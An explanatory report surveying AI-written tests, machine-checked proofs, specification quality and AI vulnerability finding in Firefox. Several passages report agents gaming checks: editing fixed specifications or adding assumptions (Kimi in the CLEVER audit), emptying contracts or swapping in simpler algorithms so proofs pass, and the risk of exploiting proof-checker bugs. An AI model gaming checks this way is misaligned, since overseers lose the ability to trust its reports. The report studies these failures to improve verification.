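Using a different model as the tester should help to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If it repeated 30% of the misreadings in the invented example instead of 60%, silent failures would fall from 6% to 3%, still three times the rate for independent errors. A model from another company can still make the same mistakes, as the shared errors on share prices showed. If models' errors continue to grow more alike, this remedy will become less effective. A team can measure how well it works now by planting misreadings in its own tasks and counting how many the second model repeats.

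Checking results against a reliable outside source of expected answers could improve fault detection the most. Hamidi and colleagues' tests triggered about a third of the faults but detected almost none, so such a source would have multiplied detections without new inputs. When a new feature has no older version or separately written program to compare against, a person may have to supply the expected answers.

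The written task description is a weaker reference. Hamidi and colleagues took the inputs that triggered faults, hid the code and asked the models to work out the expected answers from the description. Detection rose by 6.6 percentage points on average, and the highest rate was 28.6%, up from 1%. Only the test suites chosen using planted faults improved. The paper attributes the lack of improvement in the other suites to their inputs staying the same, but the inputs also stayed the same in the suites that improved, so the result needs repeating.

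Developers can also use external ground truth to train a model to write better tests. Lu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on examples of test writing, chosen for how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. It rejected 72.1% of wrong patches and accepted 51.6% of correct ones, compared with 20.8% and 25.3% for a version trained only on repairs. Its bug-fixing score on SWE-bench Verified was also higher (71.8% versus 67.5%), so training it to check better also made it a better generator, as with the models trained to judge mathematics.

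## Machine-checked proofs: success rates and cost

A machine-checked proof avoids both weaknesses of model-written tests, because it covers every input and takes the expected answers from a formal specification that the model is not allowed to change. This section covers how often models can now write such proofs and how much the proofs cost.

### How a model writes a verified program

Suppose a theatre sells tickets at €3 each and wants a program that calculates the price of *n* tickets. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, a person writes the first two lines below and a model writes the rest.

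```
method Price(n: nat) returns (total: nat)
  ensures total == 3 * n
{
  total := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n && total == 3 * i
  {
    total := total + 3;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, which requires the total to be 3 × *n* for every whole number *n*. Suppose the model's first attempt has no `invariant` line. The program is correct, but Dafny rejects it with a message that it could not prove the `ensures` line. Dafny checks a single pass through the loop rather than running it, so it needs a statement that stays true from one pass to the next. In response to the message, the model adds an `invariant` line stating that after *i* passes, the total is 3 × *i*. Dafny can then confirm that this holds at the start and after each pass. When the loop stops, *i* equals *n*, so the total is 3 × *n*, and Dafny accepts the program.

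If the model had written `i <= n` as the loop condition, the program would have charged for one ticket too many. Dafny would have rejected the program no matter what invariant the model added.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, automated this exchange:

1. The researchers' software sends the model a specification, with gaps for the code and the proof.
2. The model fills the gaps.
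3. A script searches the result for ways around the checker, such as a command to assume something false.
4. The checker runs on the complete program and either accepts it or returns error messages.
5. After a rejection, the model receives the messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in total.

The same loop works in Lean, but the model has to write out many steps that Dafny's solver would find automatically.

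A sound checker's catch rate, measured against the specification, is always 100%, but the share of correct programs that get a proof varies. If a model proves 80% of a set of correct programs, the other 20% are in effect false alarms, because the checker rejects them and a team has to check them another way.

### Success rates from 2024 to 2026

Four sets of tasks have results for both older and newer models. Bursuc and colleagues reran DafnyBench, in which a model adds invariants and other hints to existing programs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reran CLEVER, in which a model writes a specification, a program and the proofs in Lean. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attempted VeriContest, a collection of competition programs written in Rust. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on proofs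 about another set of Rust programs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier result | Later result | What changed besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 782 | 68% (June 2024) | 89% (September 2025) | Same programs and prompts |
| CLEVER | 161 | 1 task (2025) | Up to 59 tasks (2026) | Tools and working method |
| VeriContest | 1,007 | 14% (May 2026) | 100% (October 2026) | Proof language, tools and number of attempts |
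| AutoSpec | 159 | 3.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 73.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Same tools and limit on tool use |

Bursuc and colleagues describe the progress on DafnyBench as a rise from 68% to 96%, but the 68% is a single model's score, while the 96% is the share of programs that at least one of several models proved. The best single model in 2025 proved 89%, so the share of programs that a single model left unproved still fell from 32% to 11% in about 15 months.

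The same pooling raises the best-known results from Bursuc and colleagues' own benchmark, in which the model receives only a specification and must write both the program and its proof. Verus, the third language they tested, adds automatically checked proofs to Rust.

| September 2025 | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Solved by the best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |

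The tasks differed between languages, so the columns are not strictly comparable. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fixed this by using matching specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages. The languages ranked in the same order, but the best scores among the leading commercial models were only 43%, 25% and 12%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that easy tasks had inflated the earlier figures. The algorithms in *ALGOVERI* often depend on a property of a whole data structure, such as the balance of a search tree, which is harder to prove than a fact about a single step.

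They also found that repairing a failed attempt is a different skill from succeeding on the first try. Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny over 15 rounds of error messages, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, soon stopped improving.

Both CLEVER evaluations used the same scoring rule, but the original gave models ten minutes and simple ways of searching for a proof, while the later one used coding agents that could query Lean and search its library. The agents' score of 59 tasks probably understates what they could do, since about half of the benchmark's reference specifications were arguably faulty. On tasks with sound premises, end-to-end success reached 96.2%.

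The VeriContest result is the most striking and the hardest to attribute to better models. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored best. It wrote a correct program for 92% of the problems, but when given a correct program and its specification, it produced an acceptable proof for only 14%. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems that Serbanuta and colleagues, who work at a company that verifies software for customers, had derived from the 1,007 problems. But their agents could consult Lean without limit and submit up to 40 proofs for official checking, whereas GPT-5.5 had made one attempt in Verus.

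A smaller experiment helps separate these causes. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 36% on the first attempt and 98% within ten attempts. The 36% is well above GPT-5.5's 14%, although these problems were probably harder than average. Most of the remaining rise came from the chance to read error messages and try again. Opus 5.5 may also have remembered the Verus proofs, which had been public since May. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed before the main run, though a model that had seen a Verus proof might have remembered its invariant.

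Another test on ten of the theorems kept the tools fixed and varied only the model and its reasoning effort. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model, proved none of them in 43 attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight at the lowest effort setting and all ten at every higher one.

AutoSpec gives the most controlled comparison between models. Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5, released less than a year apart, worked on the same programs in the same agent, with at most 100 tool calls each. The newer model proved 19 times as many programs for less than half the reported cost. Other companies' models scored far lower, with GPT-6 Sol at 18.9%. The same model proved nine or ten of the ten theorems in Serbanuta and colleagues' test, where it had three hours per theorem. A low score can reflect a tight budget or unfamiliar tools as much as a lack of ability. When Li and Wang gave one weaker model a general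 guide to the translation software's library, it proved 51 programs instead of 17.

Li and Wang also compare their 73.0% with the best scores on other benchmarks, but several of those scores are old. Their table lists DafnyBench at 67.8%, the 2024 result, and CLEVER at 8.7%, the original figure for only one stage of the task. Most of the listed models also had ten attempts or fewer. The table is therefore weak evidence of whether AutoSpec is easier than the other benchmarks or how much the field has progressed.

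### Whole repositories

Most of these tasks involve one function or a short program. Models have done less well on real software, which consists of many parts that depend on one another.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 small Lean repositories built from existing projects, including blockchain protocols and Python libraries. Each repository has formal specifications, 2,705 in total. In a simple banking example, one specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero. An AI agent had 90 minutes to write all the functions and prove every specification.

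In August 2026, the best configuration, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, and its failures were heavily concentrated. Nine of the 16 unfinished repositories each had more than ten unproved specifications. If each specification had failed independently 13% of the time, GPT-5.5 would almost never have completed a repository with 63 specifications, the average number.

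The unproved specifications in a repository often needed the same missing invariant. In a banking program, for example, an agent might have to prove that transfers never change the total amount of money, that closing an account doesn't change the other balances, and that the monthly report adds up. All three proofs could use one lemma, a smaller helper theorem about how changing one balance affects the sum. An agent that works on each specification separately may never find it. In the repositories that agents completed, about 74% of the lines of proof belonged to such helper theorems, and nearly all of these repositories used at least one helper theorem for more than one specification.

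Agents sometimes made the proof easier by changing the program. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. A proof doesn't rule out a slow program unless the specifications cover speed. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. Zhao and colleagues saw the same thing in their tests, where the checker accepted 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's Dafny programs but only 40% also used the requested algorithm without cheating.

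Larger programs were also harder to prove in AutoSpec. Opus 5.5 proved 89% of the smaller programs, which averaged 87 lines of Rust, and 50% of the larger ones, which averaged 289. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, May 2026) reported weak early results on tasks taken from a cryptography library that the messaging service Signal uses. None of the models released in the autumn of 2026 has a published result on Vero, so the figure of 27 may already be out of date, given how much better Opus 5.5 did than its predecessors on shorter programs.

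### What a proof costs

seL4, an operating-system core whose proof took 20 person-years, is the usual point of comparison. Langley (2026) notes in *We have proof automation now* that its engineers spent about ten times as long on proof as on design and programming. seL4 has 8,700 lines of code, so they verified roughly two lines per person per working day.

Opus 5.5 took a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per VeriContest proof. In one problem, it took about two minutes and about 150 lines of Lean to prove the correctness of a short function that reverses the digits of a number and returns zero if the result is too large. The whole benchmark took 35 hours and $1,792. When a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, tried each theorem first and Opus tried only the ones Luna failed to prove, the recorded cost fell to $643, but the median proof took much longer.

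An operating-system kernel is far harder to verify than a competition program, so their costs aren't directly comparable. Within VeriContest, however, cost rose only moderately with difficulty. The hardest group of theorems cost three times as much as the easiest, and the most expensive single proof cost $5.67.

Proofs have become cheaper but not noticeably shorter, and checking still takes most of the effort. On Vero, GPT-5.5's median output was 65 lines of program and 1,077 lines of proof, or about 17 lines of proof per line of program. The ratio for seL4 was about 23, and Tan gives a usual range of 3 to 10 for published projects. For every agent on Vero, the median amount of code reached its final level by the halfway point, and the agents then worked mainly on proofs.

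A proof's length matters less when nobody has to read it. Langley points out that once the statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters, with two exceptions. People may have to adapt the proof when the program changes, and a proof can be complicated enough to exhaust the checker's memory. Adapting proofs is much less of a problem if a model can quickly write a new one.

These prices also exclude the cost of writing the specification, because the benchmarks supply it. Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how well their results carry over to customers' software, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

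### A compression library and the Riemann hypothesis

Claude's conversion of the compression library zlib to Lean is a test on software that people actually use. De Moura reports that Claude worked with little human guidance. It tested and proved correct a version written for readability rather than speed. It then began a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the readable one, but had not finished when de Moura wrote. The verified version therefore could not yet replace the fast C code that other programs rely on. De Moura acknowledges that zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system and has a clear public standard, but he had not expected even this much to be possible yet.

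On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than any person could review.

Other people's computers checked it within hours. The log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows that all the files had compiled by 16:43 UTC that day and that Lean's kernel had accepted every one by about 18:17. An independently written kernel then checked the exported proof in 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after confirming four things:

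- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- The files compiled without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem that Alpöge's files proved was exactly the statement in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several different kernels accepted the proof.

Checking kept up with generation in this case. Five days after the first release, people at Anthropic posted a version of only about 76,000 lines. The next day, Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels had accepted it in a five-hour run. Human understanding is moving more slowly. Rubinstein's guide for mathematicians, written with the help of models from three companies, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on 13 steps it did not prove.

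That year, AI models became good enough at finding bugs to expose several in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls the worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the requested proof, though he had not seen one do so unprompted.

Lean's developers responded partly by using the same models. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel called con-leche and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and does less computation than the official kernel. A month later, it was one of the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof. Stronger models thus helped restore the confidence in the checker that they had weakened, which supports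 the optimists' claim that checking benefits from the same progress as generation.

The Riemann hypothesis was also an ideal case, because experts had already agreed on the formal statement and hundreds of people wanted to know the answer. Less famous results get less attention. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, but only about 45% came with any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Even for the papers with code, nobody had yet systematically confirmed that the Lean theorems matched the papers' results and contained no hidden assumptions. Models had produced mathematics faster than people had arranged to check it, although much of the technology for checking it existed.

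### Catching up with ordinary programming

Models became good at writing programs before they became good at proving them correct. Opus 4.5 repaired 80.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified but proved only 3.8% of AutoSpec's programs correct, a difference of 77 percentage points. Since then, the best bug-fixing score has reached at least 95.0% and the best AutoSpec score 73.0%, which leaves a difference of at least 22 points.

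Part of that narrowing was inevitable, because bug fixing had little room left to improve. The share of failures fell from 19.1% to 5.0% for bug fixing and from 96.2% to 27.0% for proof, both by a factor of nearly four. By that measure, proof improved about as fast as bug fixing. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks are unrelated and the top-scoring models differ. The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified also probably make bug fixing look better than it is.

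VeriContest avoids the first problem by testing program writing and proof writing on the same tasks. In May 2026, the best model wrote correct programs 92% of the time and proofs 14% of the time. Five months later, all the benchmark's programs had proofs. Proof writing has therefore caught up for short programs with a ready-made specification, at least when the model has good tools and can retry. It is still behind for whole repositories, and the evidence covers too short a period to show how quickly that gap is closing.

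Success on benchmarks has so far had little effect on the software people use. Bursuc and colleagues say that only "a tiny fraction of all software" has been formally verified, but give no percentage. Tan describes the verified part as a narrow set of critical components, mainly operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptography and access-control systems. De Moura counts more than 8,000 public GitHub repositories that contain Lean code, but the count includes pure mathematics.

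Even well-known examples may have a proof for only part of the system. For Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, which Cloudflare and MongoDB also use, the proofs cover a formal model written in Lean. The production version is written in Rust, and Amazon relies on extensive testing to show that the two agree.

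## Whether the specification says what was wanted

A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification describes what someone wanted. Models now write specifications as well as programs and proofs, so a model that misunderstands a request can write the wrong specification, then a program and a valid proof that the program meets it.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

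Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies in Dafny only that the output must be in order:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line means that no number in the output *b* is larger than a number that comes after it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so Dafny accepts the program as correct.

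The missing condition is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, and even that is easy to state incorrectly. The table shows which outputs three versions of the specification accept for the input 3, 1, 3.

| Output | In order | In order, same values | In order, same values equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 5, 8 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
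| 1, 3 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| 1, 3, 3 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

In Dafny, the last version needs one more line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which requires the two lists to contain the same items, each the same number of times, in any order. With that line, Dafny rejects the program above. The specification might still be incomplete for a different use. A shop that sorts its orders by price may want equally priced orders to stay in the sequence they arrived, and only the shop can supply that condition.

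A specification can also be empty because it covers too few inputs. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Type-checking* with a simple request to return, for any whole number *x*, a whole number *y* greater than *x*. They wrote several specifications and tested each on six correct results, six wrong results and three inputs it had to cover.

| Inputs covered | Condition on the result | Correct results accepted | Wrong results rejected | Required inputs covered |
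|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| All | *y* ≥ *x* | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| All | *y* = *x* + 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Only *x* > 0 | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| None | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The specification in the last row gets a perfect score for its condition on the result, but any program satisfies it because it requires nothing for any input. An evaluation that tests only that condition would miss this. The researchers wrote these specifications themselves, so the experiment does not show how often models make the same mistake.

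### When the reference is wrong

To measure how well models write specifications, researchers need reference specifications for comparison. CLEVER, the Lean benchmark on which agents recently did far better than earlier models, includes one for each of its 161 tasks. A model gets credit for its own specification only if the model proves it equivalent to the reference.

In May 2026, Sosso and colleagues audited this method with agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Over two or three runs, the agents wrote arguably valid specifications for between 87.0% and 98.8% of the tasks, but proved equivalence to the reference for only 29% to 42%. The agents themselves judged which specifications were arguably valid, and the researchers systematically inspected those judgements only for Claude.

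The references caused most of the shortfall. People had written them, and 80 of the 161 were arguably faulty. CLEVER's designers reviewed every one of these findings and accepted them all. In 48 cases, the fault was a slip in expressing the idea in Lean, such as a missing pair of parentheses. Nair and colleagues give an example in which the task was to calculate the area of a triangle. The intended specification had two parts:

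- if the base is 0, the area is 0; and
- if the base is not 0, twice the area divided by the base equals the height.

Because the specification lacked the right parentheses, Lean parsed both parts as applying only when the base is 0. For a triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 3, a program could return 999 and still satisfy the specification.

Another 13 references were sound but reflected only one of several reasonable readings of the task. For example, one task description requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't specify whether a single-digit month is acceptable. A model that follows a different reading from the reference fails the comparison without having made a mistake.

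The comparison can also succeed when both specifications are worthless. CLEVER tests whether every program that meets either specification also meets the other, which is trivially true if no program can meet either one. Claude proved two such equivalences.

Proving programs correct was a poor way to find the faults. Of the 81 tasks with a faulty reference or helper definition, Claude wrote and proved programs for 34 and reported a faulty specification at that stage for only 44. Agents found many more faults by writing a second specification and trying to prove it equivalent to the first. Counting both methods, GPT-5.4 and Kimi together flagged 77 of the 81 (95%) and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 sound tasks.

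That is strong evidence for the optimists, because the models caught mistakes that experts had made and overlooked. But the 95% may be too high, since the list of faults came from Claude's runs and would omit any that all the models missed.

Other ways of scoring specifications have their own problems. Nair and colleagues measured the structural similarity between a specification for whole-number square roots and its reference. The score was 0.435 out of 1, although Lean had confirmed that the two were equivalent. They also ran four specification-writing systems, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on 189 tasks with example inputs and outputs. Of the 469 specifications that did not pass the examples, 357 had run into errors in the testing software, so the results are weak evidence of how good the specifications were.

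### Whether newer models do better

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked models to write specifications in the proof language Rocq for the 164 short Python exercises in the HumanEval benchmark. They checked whether each specification accepted hundreds of known correct results and rejected ten wrong ones, which avoided the need to prove two specifications equivalent. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the proofs that a specification accepted a given result.

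| Model | Specifications that compiled | Specifications that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0% | 28.0% |

Newer models did much better, but for OpenAI's two models the improvement came mostly from writing valid Rocq more often. Of the specifications that compiled, 29% of GPT-4o's and 23% of GPT-5's passed. GPT-4o may have written valid Rocq mainly for the easiest exercises, which would inflate its 29%.

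The low pass rates also reflect the limits of the prover. Even specifications written and reviewed by human experts passed only 30.5% of the time, because Gemini often failed to find the necessary proofs. Gemini's own specifications came close to that, at 28.0%. The models were also given a correct program for each exercise, which they would not have when specifying something new. If the program they are given is faulty, they may copy its mistake into the specification, as they do when writing tests. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) puts such specifications in a separate category, "misled".

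*From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang and Sun, October 2026) shows a small trend in both proof and specification. Wang and Sun gave models a plain-language description of each HumanEval exercise. The model wrote a C program and a contract, a specification attached to a function, and a proof tool checked the program against the contract. If the proof failed, the model could revise several times. A separate check, partly done by a model, then compared each proved program's contract with the original description.

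| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 77 (47.0%) | 95 (57.9%) |
| Proved, and the contract matched the request | 53 (32.3%) | 73 (44.5%) |
| Difference | 24 (14.7 points) | 22 (13.4 points) |
| Contract had no content specific to the task | 24 | 9 |
| Contract contradicted the request or was unclear | 0 | 13 |

Both success rates rose by similar amounts, so specification stayed about as far behind proof as before. The share of proved programs with unsuitable contracts fell from 31% to 23%.

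The kind of failure also changed. All of GPT-4.1's unsuitable contracts were nearly empty, such as ones requiring only that the program use memory safely. Most of GPT-5.4's either contradicted the request or were too unclear to match to it. A contradiction can be harder to notice than an empty contract, which fits the pessimists' claim that better models leave subtler faults.

These results come from two models from one company on one benchmark, and the numbers in the last two rows are small. The standard for a match was generous, since a contract could pass by covering only part of the request. One expert reviewed 298 proved programs from the main experiments and agreed with the check's verdict on 290.

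The proof rate alone is misleading, as results from another company's model show. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 124 of the programs, 29 more than GPT-5.4, but it produced only four more that were both proved and had a suitable contract. Another 47 of its programs had contracts with no real content.

The way a system responds to failed proofs can matter more than the choice of model. Wang and Sun's usual method first tries to repair only the contract, and lets the model change the program too only if the program seems to be blocking the proof. On a second benchmark, this method proved 61 of 70 programs, and 56 of those had suitable contracts. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 rewrite both after every failure, it still proved 58, but only 9 had suitable contracts, because it had made most of the proofs easy by emptying the contracts.

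Models seem to do much worse when nobody tells them which properties matter. In Stanford's *VeriBench*, an agent must translate a Python program into Lean, decide what to prove about it and write the proofs. Agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced files that always compiled, but their theorems covered only about 10% of the properties in the human-curated references. Some theorems were true of any program. In one task, a function copies data into a buffer and must refuse if the data is too long. A theorem about what it returns after a successful copy would miss this refusal, which separates the safe version from an unsafe one.

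A model estimated the 10%, and an agent gets no credit for a useful theorem that the reference lacks. The contrast with CLEVER is still large, probably partly because CLEVER's descriptions already explain what each function should do.

Describing a whole system is even harder. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on TLA+, a language for modelling systems made of interacting parts. With the best of four prompting methods, the models' specifications passed an automatic checker in 8.6% of runs. Stronger commercial models would probably do better.

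Most of the encouraging evidence comes from HumanEval, a collection of tasks that has been public since 2021. CLEVER adapted its tasks from the same collection. We can infer little from this evidence about whether models can specify a payroll system or an unfamiliar company's ordering rules.

### Shorter statements and simpler programs

Optimists reply that people can get help checking a specification, which is often much shorter than the program. The main theorem about Claude's version of zlib covers an entire compressor and decompressor in a few lines. But a short request does not always lead to a short specification. Yang and colleagues give the example of a function that sorts every third item in a list and leaves the others where they are. Its specification has three conditions and fills more than a dozen lines, while a Python programmer could write the function in about three lines.

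In such cases, a slow but obvious program can serve as the specification. A programmer could write the simplest possible sorting function, try it on a few lists, and then ask a model to prove that a much faster version always gives the same output. Claude began this kind of proof for zlib. Yang and colleagues found that specifications containing small runnable functions were also shorter and easier to prove things about. Their strongest models used such functions about as often as human experts did.

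The simple program still has to be right. If its author applies the landlords' €1,000 limit to each landlord instead of each property, the proof will guarantee that the fast version makes the same mistake. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) reports a success rate of 86.6% on one specification benchmark, but its method tests each draft against a trusted program, which may not exist for a new product.

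### Explaining and probing a specification

A model can also translate a specification into ordinary language. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested whether this helps by showing 86 programmers short Python functions, each with a model-written condition that the function's result was supposed to satisfy. Some conditions came with an explanation.

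Participants recognised 74% of the correct conditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident about both. That is a catch rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%, which gives a *J* of 0.23. One function returned the values that two lists had in common, without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right result is a single 1, but the incorrect condition required 1, 1. Only 10% of participants noticed the mistake.

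Explanations did not improve accuracy overall, even when they described the condition exactly. Incomplete explanations lowered accuracy compared with exact ones, and participants were more confident with them than with no explanation. The conditions came from old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A newer model might give a clearer explanation, but it could hardly give a more faithful one than an exact description.

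Concrete examples are more promising. When 10 other programmers thought aloud, they usually worked through an input that broke a condition before rejecting the condition, though mostly to confirm a suspicion. Lahiri proposes that models use tests to settle likely misunderstandings with the user. For the sorting function, a model could have the user choose whether [3, 1, 3] should become [1, 3] or [1, 3, 3]. Anyone who knows what the function is for can choose without reading any logic.

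However, the model has to produce the right question. In the CLEVER audit, Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list every reasonable reading of each task where its previous specification had not matched the reference. The reference was sound for 24 of these tasks. Claude gave up to four readings of each, and produced a match for only nine.

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) tests how much AI agents can do without human specifications. It describes a GitHub workflow in which agents study an existing program, write specifications for it and prove theorems in Lean, with almost no human labour. Applied to three real codebases, the workflow produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

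This supports the optimists, because the agents' specifications can't just have copied whatever the autopilot did. But an agent can find a bug with only one correct expectation that the program violates, while guaranteeing that the autopilot behaves as its makers want would require specifications that include every important expectation. Counting theorems doesn't measure this, because a dozen theorems about the order of a sorting function's output could all be true of a program that always returns an empty list.

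### What lies outside the proof

Even a good specification usually covers only part of a system. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) tested this in April 2026 on lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib. A Claude agent was asked to attack the code, with the theorems and documentation removed so that nothing would reveal it had been proved correct. Over about 19 hours, the agent's tools ran the program more than 105 million times on altered or malformed files.

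They found no memory errors in the compiled Lean application code, but found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that opens zip archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could falsely declare that it contained several exabytes of data, and the program would run out of memory trying to allocate space for it. The ordinary `unzip` tool checks the declared size first.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To reserve space for *n* bytes of data, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own records. If *n* was close to the largest number the computer could store, the sum wrapped round to a small number. The runtime then reserved a tiny space and could write far more data than would fit. The proofs relied on the runtime working correctly. A developer has since proposed a fix.

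The proof worked as intended, and the faults were in parts of the system it did not cover. An attacker can search those parts first, so a user needs to know which parts the proof covers.

Definitions and assumptions can mislead a reader even within the proved part. A theorem may state that a function's output is "sorted", but its meaning depends on the definition of that word. If the definition accidentally includes every list, the theorem looks right but guarantees nothing. A proof may also assume that the program always stops or that its input is never empty, which may be false in use. If the assumptions contradict one another, any statement follows from them.

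A model under pressure to finish a proof has an incentive to change what it has to prove. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi often edited parts of the file that it was supposed to leave alone, sometimes adding an assumption to the theorem or rewriting a fixed specification. Some failed attempts counted as successes until the researchers added a check that restored the original text.

Software can compare a finished theorem with an approved statement, such as the one Lean's users have for the Riemann hypothesis, and list any unproved assumptions. But a company that wants to verify its payroll software has no approved statement. It would have to define terms such as "overtime" itself, and someone who knows its pay rules would have to read those definitions.

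## AI bug finding and code review

Most software has no formal specification, so teams find bugs by reading the code and trying to make it fail. AI models now do both, and the value of their findings depends largely on the evidence that comes with them.

Suppose a swimming pool adds a children's discount to its booking program, and an AI reviews the change. The AI reports that the program crashes when a customer leaves the date of birth blank, which anyone can check in seconds by leaving it blank. It also comments that the discount rule belongs with the other prices, not in the code that draws the booking page. Running the program can't settle that, so someone who knows the software has to decide.

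In almost any program, a crash is a sign of a bug, and a checker can recognize it without knowing what the program is for. If the pessimists are right that checking requires an external source of truth, models should be much better at finding crashes than at judging designs.

### Old vulnerabilities in Firefox

The most striking results come from Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Its code has undergone decades of security review and fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to find ones that make it fail.

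Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the company's first attempts to use AI to find vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit. Models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read risky parts of the code, but too many of their reports were wrong for the method to be practical.

In early 2026, a team at Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for bugs and sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The search led to 22 published vulnerabilities and found 90 other bugs. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* explains that the reports included small test cases, so engineers could quickly reproduce each problem, and the first fixes followed within hours. Mozilla rated 14 of the vulnerabilities as high severity. *Partnering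 with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

Firefox 150, released in April, fixed another 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox version with the fixes | 148 | 150 |
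| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high severity | 14 | 180 |

The newer model explains only part of the twelvefold rise. Anthropic's search began with one component, the JavaScript engine, while Mozilla later built its own system and ran it on many machines at once. That system had already found many vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6. Mozilla credits both better models and improvements in its own methods, and says each new model improved every stage of the work, from finding a fault to explaining it.

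The system gives a model one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test that triggers it. The model has to run the test and drop any suspected bugs it can't reproduce. This helps filter out the false alarms that such a prompt would cause if the model only wrote comments. Other software then removes duplicates of known bugs, and engineers rate and fix the rest.

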